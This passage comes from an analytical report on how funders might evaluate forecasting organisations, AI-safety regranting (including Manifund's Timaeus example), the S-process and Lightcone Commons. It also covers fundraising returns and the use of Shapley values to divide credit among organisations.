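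Lifland also runs an annual survey of AI forecasts and sees a risk that readers will infer too much from it. In another comment on Abramovitch's post, he says some people treat high scores on a few questions as a reason to trust particular forecasters. He is unsure how much the survey has achieved, but setting up the 2026 edition took him only 18 hours, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

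A participant in the LessWrong discussion warned that readers of prediction markets who don't check how much money is behind a price, or exactly how the question will resolve, may become "confidently wrong". Large bets also give people a reason to interfere with the evidence. The participant mentioned death threats to a journalist whose report on a missile attack affected a bet, and an investigation into possible tampering with an airport thermometer. A donor who subsidises public markets should count such harms against them.

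### A prediction market that spies rarely used

The most detailed study of adoption comes from the American intelligence agencies. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If that share traded at 0.6 points, the implied chance of a test was about 60%. Over ten years, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the market.

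*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why the market had so little effect. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. The agencies also funded the research that first identified superforecasters. They circulated its training materials, but no interviewee knew of a finished report that used its forecasts.

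The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency decided that running a permanent service was not its job, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, who had worked in government for a median of 12 years. They asked how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. One answer could count under several obstacles.

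| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers don't know what to do with a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people know the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new tool |
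| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they can't follow |

Some analysts had reasons to avoid the market. It gave a junior employee's view as much weight as a senior expert's, and a record of numerical forecasts could later show who had been wrong. One former analyst admitted he had thought the market was for bored colleagues without real jobs.

Another interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether something has a 20% or a 40% chance. If that is true, better forecasts would have little value even if every official read them. The difference does matter in the safeguard example, where 20% and 40% fall on either side of the 25% threshold and lead to opposite decisions. To find out how common such cases are, an agency would have to start with its decisions and work out which probabilities would change them.

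Many interviewees thought the solution was a senior "champion" who asked to see the forecasts. If the president's daily briefing included them, analysts elsewhere would have a reason to use them too. Sixty per cent of the interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

Samotin and colleagues discuss the study's limits. They found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so most of them probably liked forecasting more than a typical analyst does. Interviewees could also be wrong about why their colleagues ignored the market. Counting citations leaves out analysts who looked at a market price, changed their minds and never mentioned it.

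Researchers disagree about whether the market was more accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found it significantly more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The reports seldom gave numerical probabilities, so five analysts who had not worked on them estimated the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the evidence did not yet justify the conclusion, because some of the reports' apparent errors could have arisen when the analysts turned phrases such as "a fair chance" into percentages.

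### Whether readers change their minds

Stastny and Lehner's study also comes closest to an experiment on how officials respond to forecasts. The five analysts gave their own probabilities before reading each report and could revise them afterwards. On average, reading the reports did not make them more accurate. When they revised a probability in the opposite direction from what a report implied, they tended to be right to do so. But these were ordinary written reports, five readers are too few to represent a government, and the study measured beliefs rather than decisions.

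The economist who suggested pooling unpublished cases said in 2026 that she knew of no randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions and was preparing one. In such a trial, researchers could ask 200 officials to choose between two plans, give half of them the forecast, and ask everyone to choose again. If 15% of those with the forecast switched, compared with 5% of the others, the forecast would have changed about 10% of decisions. Researchers still could not tell whether the new choices were better unless the outcomes of both plans eventually became known.

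In her own work, she already asks people to forecast an experiment's result before she runs it, which helps her decide how many participants she needs. If they expect a small effect, she can recruit more people or drop the experiment before spending the money. This use is modest, but a researcher can say exactly what the forecast changed.

### Governments and companies as customers

British civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies have made daily predictions on a site called Cosmic Bazaar, according to an *Economist* article quoted in *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, a discussion on a military forum. The former Treasury adviser says the government has since closed its internal forecasting market. In his experience, senior officials often needed help deciding which risks to worry about before they could use a probability. A minister's staff would probably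 send back a briefing with a bare percentage as too technical.

Such accounts are evidence against the belief that policymakers will use accurate forecasts if someone publishes them, a belief that fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* calls the supply-side theory.

Some organisations pay for forecasts. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that Good Judgment has attracted interest from finance, energy, logistics, philanthropy and defence, and earns money from consulting, training and selling access to its forecasters. The Swift Centre says most of its income comes from organisations that want help with decisions, including leading AI companies, and that it is advising a British minister's team.

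Paying clients are better evidence of demand for forecasts than visitors to a free website. Critics of Coefficient's programme argued in 2024 that if forecasts were useful, many more companies would buy them. Others replied that executives may avoid good forecasts because they look foolish if their predictions prove wrong, while shareholders get most of the benefit of better decisions. That could explain why companies buy too few forecasts, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would act on free ones.

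Clients may also pay for forecasts without being ready to follow them. In March and April 2025, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, collected forecasts of how much the United States would cut its health aid. Forecasters expected cuts of about 50%, with a range from 15% to 90%. GiveWell thought the forecasts might help it decide where to send money, but it put little weight on any particular figure. It mainly concluded that large cuts were plausible, and it might have reached that conclusion from news reports alone.

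### How think tanks measure influence

Rosenberg wants funders to compare his institute with think tanks and with groups that publish data for general use. These organisations also try to influence decisions they don't control, and several people usually contribute to each decision. He says most attempts to evaluate these organisations have disappointed him, but his institute has adopted one of their usual measures, prominent citations, and sets targets for it.

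| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the press | Journalists find the work credible or interesting | A surprising forecast may attract more attention than a useful one |
| Citations in official reports | People who advise governments have seen the work | An author may add the citation after reaching a conclusion |
| Briefings and meetings | Officials are willing to listen | An organisation can hold many meetings that change nothing |
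| Paid commissions | A client values the work | The client may want support for an existing plan |
| A decision that officials attribute to the work | Someone says it made a difference | Officials may be polite, or forget other influences |

The measures lower in the table are generally closer to what a funder wants, but they are harder to collect and often confidential. Citations are public and easy to count, so an organisation under pressure to prove its worth may concentrate on getting cited. It could then choose questions that interest journalists instead of duller ones that a regulator needs answered.

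Forecasters have an advantage over most think tanks because decision-makers can tie a probability to a plan in advance. James Taylor, writing in a journal of the International Institute of Forecasters, recommends first building a formal model of the decision, then using it to identify the relevant forecasts. In the safeguard example, the company would write down that it will buy if the forecast exceeds 25%. An evaluator could later check whether the forecast exceeded that threshold and whether the company followed its plan.

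At least one organisation has used forecasts to make decisions. A participant in the LessWrong discussion used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. He also built a website to text subscribers if the probability of a launch on the markets rose above 90%. Abramovitch found the example interesting but did not change his mind.

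The Forecasting Research Institute could also ask its confidential clients to record their plans before seeing a forecast. An AI company, for example, would tell an independent reviewer what it planned to do and what probability would make it reconsider. The reviewer could then publish how many clients changed their plans, without naming them. If six of 20 participating clients did, donors would learn far more about the institute's influence than they can from its citations.

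## Regranting, shared infrastructure and the division of credit

Meta projects are also at least one step removed from their results. A regranting programme does good only through the people it pays, an office through its tenants, and a fundraising group through the charities that receive the donations. Each needs its own measure of success, and several organisations often claim credit for the same result.

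### Regranting

Regranting means giving money to chosen individuals who then make grants on their own judgement. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. It gives each regrantor a budget, publishes the grants and handles the payments. Manifund (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs.

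Manifund argues that many people know a few promising researchers whom professional grantmakers haven't noticed. Their first $100,000 of grants may therefore do more good than the last $100,000 a professional gives away. For example, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS and later helped fund Hoogland's new research group, Timaeus.

Such closeness can also create conflicts of interest. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) reviewed six Manifund regrants and thought three of them fitted the programme less well. In one of those three, Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 of his budget to a new publication from the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson, who works for Manifund, considered this a reasonable use of the money but pointed out that donors who like Hendrycks's projects can fund them directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication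 was only a few weeks old and that one of his earlier grants would have been a fairer example.

A funder can judge regrantors by whether their grantees later raise more money and by what those grantees produce. In 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. That shows other donors liked his work, but donors are also influenced by who has already backed a grantee. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that public support from Manifund's regrantors helped Timaeus win later grants. Whether others use a grantee's work is better evidence. For example, a $190,000 regrant helped pay for a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, which Manifund says is now the standard test for methods that make models forget such knowledge.

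### How the S-process works

The S-process lets several donors share the advice of several evaluators without everyone having to agree. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. Tallinn is the fund's main donor. The "S" stands for simulation, because participants can see in the software where the money would go if they changed their minds. A typical round has five steps:

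1. Each evaluator draws a value curve for each application. The curve shows how much good they expect from the next dollar, given how much the project already has. In a 2021 round, evaluators set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
2. The evaluators discuss their main disagreements and revise their curves.
3. Donors draw similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs.
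4. The software takes a turn for each evaluator in succession. At each turn it gives a small sum, such as $1,000, to the application that this evaluator's curves currently rank highest.
5. Donors look at the result, make any final changes and commit the money.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $60,000 each, and both assume that the value of each additional dollar falls linearly as funding grows. If the first dollar is worth v and additional money is worth nothing beyond m dollars, the next dollar after x dollars is worth v(1 − x/m).

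| Project | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Grant under the S-process | Grant if their curves were averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Starts at 10, useless beyond $100,000 | Worthless | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Workshop | Starts at 6, useless beyond $60,000 | Worthless | $10,000 | $0 |
| Office | Worthless | Starts at 10, useless beyond $200,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Ana gives her first $40,000 to the fellowship. At that point, she values the next dollar to the fellowship at 6, the same as the first dollar to the workshop, so she splits the remaining $20,000 evenly between them. Ben thinks both projects are worthless but can't stop her from funding them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about.

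The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much a grant can depend on one panel of evaluators. That round had three panels and a simulated evaluator, which averaged everyone's curves and allocated about 10% of the $34.3 million. All of MATS's $289,000 came from one panel, with nothing from the other two or the simulated evaluator.

Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much they could spend. If the fellowship persuaded Ana that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000, its curve would fall half as fast and it would get all of her $60,000. An evaluator in the 2021 round concluded that applicants did better by asking for a lot of money.

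Lightcone Commons uses the same basic process with more donors. Donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If one donor has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $3 million and would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 into $25,000 and $75,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. If any donor changes their plans at the end, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own final list.

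Evaluators at the older fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), have little time for each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that SFF expected each evaluator to work about 30 hours in 2026 but had more than 200 applications, which leaves under nine minutes for each. He has sometimes spent several times the expected hours. Another evaluator, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, complains that the process is slow and unpleasant, but guesses that its grants still achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. According to SFF, a round takes six to eight months.

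Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them advances $10,000 to a project, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the person's budget. Evaluators receive a 2% fee, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to tell donors that there are plenty of good projects and no reason to tell them to wait.

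The process also records how much evaluators value each application, whether or not it gets money. In three years, a donor could compare the projects that only Ana rated highly with those that only Ben did, then decide which of them to trust with more money.

### Offices and fundraising groups

Constellation and similar offices can report how many people use their desks, but the desks may be full only because they are free. How much tenants would pay is more informative. Suppose a desk costs $1,500 a month to provide. If 90 of 100 tenants would pay that much, the office hardly needs a grant. If only ten would, most tenants value their desks at less than they cost. A funder might still subsidise the others if their presence helps other people, for example if a researcher's advice over lunch saves someone else a month of work.

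Willingness to pay also depends on how much money tenants have. A large organisation can easily afford a desk that an independent researcher would make better use of. A funder that supports both could offer each tenant a choice between the desk and $1,500 a month, and see which they choose.

People sometimes show what a free service is worth to them by donating. One alignment researcher gave Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, everything they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk. They said they would have made far less progress without LessWrong. But people who get little from LessWrong have no reason to say so.

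Fundraising groups have a more obvious measure, which is how much money they move to good charities for each dollar they spend. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that the groups in its effective-giving portfolio moved about $300 million in 2025, with an average return of about 5 to 6 times. These groups mostly raise money for global health and development. For ten newer grantees, which moved about $14 million between them, Coefficient says it adjusted the return for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway. Such a return is roughly:

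Return = money moved × share not given otherwise × quality of the charities / cost

If a group spends $1 million to move $10 million to charities 90% as good as the funder's benchmark, its return depends heavily on the share of that money donors would not otherwise have given. The return is 5.4 if the share is 60%, and 1.8 if it is 20%. Nobody can observe this share, and Coefficient is commissioning research to estimate it better.

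Dividing Coefficient's $300 million by 5.5 gives about $55 million, but the fund reports only "more than $30 million" in grants since 2022, for all its work. Either the adjustments removed much of the $300 million, or Coefficient's definition of cost includes other funders' money.

Even a perfectly measured return of 5 means only that a dollar of fundraising brings charities five good dollars. It doesn't measure what the charities achieve with the money. If a malaria programme saves half as many lives per dollar as expected, the fundraising did half as much good, but the reported return stays the same unless someone lowers the benchmark. The ratio also can't show whether fundraising is better than career programmes. Coefficient asks whether the quick feedback from donations is drawing it away from careers, whose effects are slower and harder to measure.

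### Testing Manifund's best example

Manifund's most prominent success is Timaeus. In August 2023 four regrantors gave Hoogland's team $143,200 to explore a new way of studying how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, the alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants as investments in a start-up. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. On that basis, the regrants would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

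The grants are easy to confirm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records list $426,000 for Timaeus in late 2023 and $29,400 from a related programme. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later grant of $1,557,000. Coefficient Giving confirms the $160 million on its site, but describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, which leaves a base of $108 million.

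The size of the return is much less certain than the size of the grants. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and uses 20% to allow for Irving's importance. It also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year, but leaves out the dilution this would cause. If a start-up sold 20% of itself in each of three later years, its first investors would keep 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake.

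| Change to Manifund's calculation | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 times | $7.6M |
| Count only the $108M base | 36 times | $5.2M |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% | 27 times | $3.8M |
| Allow for 20% dilution in each later year | 27 times | $3.9M |

Any one of these changes makes the claim that Timaeus alone repaid the whole regranting budget doubtful or false. The comparison with a start-up has a deeper problem, because investors pay for a share of future profits, whereas a grant is only money to spend. Resolution could spend all $160 million without discovering anything useful, and Manifund's formula would still give a 53-fold return.

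The formula also leaves out what would have happened without the regrants. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that the regrants helped it start several months sooner and made its finances more secure. Those months may have been valuable, but they are a much smaller achievement than creating a fifth of Resolution. By Manifund's method, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 grants to Timaeus would be worth about $24 million, so the example hardly shows that regranting finds better projects than the S-process.

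One success picked afterwards is also little evidence about a whole portfolio. If each early grant had a 1% chance of a spectacular result regardless of who chose it, 100 grants would include at least one such result 63% of the time. Manifund had an AI model rank its past regrants and took its six published examples from the top eight. That is a sensible way to find successes to write about, but it doesn't show how likely the next batch is to contain another, which a hits-based donor needs to know.

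A review of every grant in a given period would be more informative. Nuño Sempere's retrospective on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants is an early example in AI safety. It is mainly of historical interest now, because those grants predate Manifund's regranting by at least four years. Manifund's full list of 2023 grants is public, so a reviewer could record what each project promised, delivered and cost, including projects with no visible results.

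### When three organisations claim one hire

MATS, Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient could all claim Timaeus as a success. Each claim may be fair on its own, but a donor who adds them up will count Timaeus four times.

Suppose a researcher takes a safety job but would not have done so if a course, a conference or the employer's opening had been missing. Each then has a counterfactual impact of one hire, so adding up their impacts counts the same hire three times. If instead either of two courses would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has zero counterfactual impact, even though removing both would have prevented the hire.

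Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory that always divides the total exactly. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what they add on arrival:

Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of participants, S is any group that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is what it achieves. The sum covers every such group. When the course, the conference and the employer are all necessary, the hire happens only when the last one is added. Each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. When either of two courses is enough, the first one added makes the difference. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

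| What the hire required | Counterfactual impact | Total claimed | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A course, a conference and an employer | 1 each | 3 | 1/3 each |
| Either of two courses | 0 each | 0 | 1/2 each |
| An employer and either of two courses | Employer 1; courses 0 each | 1 | Employer 2/3; courses 1/6 each |

The employer's share grows as more people could fill the job. With seven equally good applicants who have nothing else to do, the employer gets 87.5% of the value and each applicant about 1.8%. (Sempere gives 85.7% and 2.4%, which are the figures for six applicants.)

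A funder considering a marginal grant needs to know its counterfactual value, given what everyone else is going to do. Suppose a hire worth $100,000 depends on a course, a conference and an employer, each of which needs $40,000. If the conference and the employer are already funded, a $40,000 grant to the course produces the full $100,000. The course's Shapley value is only about $33,000, so a funder who relied on it would wrongly reject the grant. If either of two courses alone would produce the hire, each has a Shapley value of $50,000, but funding the second adds nothing.

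A funder that pays for all three has to compare the total benefit with the total cost. Otherwise it would spend $120,000 on a hire worth $100,000, because each grant looks good when considered alone. It would make the opposite mistake if it closed both interchangeable courses because each had zero impact while the other was running. After closing one, it has to recalculate the impact of the other, which has become necessary.

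Sempere argues that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up with worse results. In his example, 20 people can each do a project worth 10 alone, or all join one worth 100 that needs every one of them. Each can claim a counterfactual impact of 100 for the joint project, but working separately would achieve 200 in total. Each person's Shapley value would be 5 in the joint project and 10 alone, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to work separately. They could also avoid the mistake by comparing the two totals before they start.

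Shapley values also depend on how an evaluator groups the participants. If the conference's venue and organisers count separately, and both were necessary, the course's share of the hire falls from a third to a quarter. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that sends reminders for a government vaccination programme gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. Funders can use the method to stop grantees' reports from adding up to more than the total if they all agree on the groups first.

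### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

An independent evaluator could assess such claims for donors, as GiveWell does for global health charities. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone published similar estimates for AI safety, such as how much giving a particular group $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could do this nearly as rigorously as GiveWell, because evaluators would have to invent many of the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and small changes could greatly alter the results. He still thought people should publish more estimates, and cited Sempere's 2021 models as a rare attempt.

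Claire Zabel, who works at Coefficient and used to work at GiveWell, added that AI safety changes too quickly. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, but a line of AI research can go out of fashion in a few. An election can quickly make a group that works with one political party much less useful. She thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would use the results, and that comparisons with global health depend on difficult questions such as how much future people matter.

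Austin Chen of Manifund gave more practical reasons. He said that few people can do such analysis well, and that in a small field they would have to criticise people they know. Coefficient and Longview already have money and donors, so publishing their analyses would expose them to criticism for little gain. In 2025 Chen hoped that Manifund would soon publish some rough estimates. By April 2026 it had produced the comparison of AI safety videos and had nothing else planned.

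Donors have partial substitutes. Longview advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and runs a pooled fund for smaller donors. Longview reports that 2,171 people gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Those donors get professional judgement without studying individual charities, but the same organisation chooses the grants and reports on them. Lightcone Commons lets donors read competing evaluations before they commit money, but the public can't see the evaluations, and the evaluators earn more when donors follow their advice.

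Zabel's point about the number of donors may weaken if many employees of AI companies start giving. An evaluator that costs $1 million a year and guides $20 million in grants would pay for itself if it made those grants 5% more valuable. But it would need funding that didn't depend on the groups it assessed, which is hard to find when one funder provides most of the field's money.

Neel Nanda suggested publishing estimates based on stated assumptions. For example, an evaluator could rank projects once for donors who expect advanced AI within five years and again for those who expect it in 30. Donors could then choose the ranking that matched their views. An evaluator could also begin with questions that don't depend on those views, such as whether a fellowship's placement figures are accurate, what each placement cost, and which other organisations have claimed credit for the same people.
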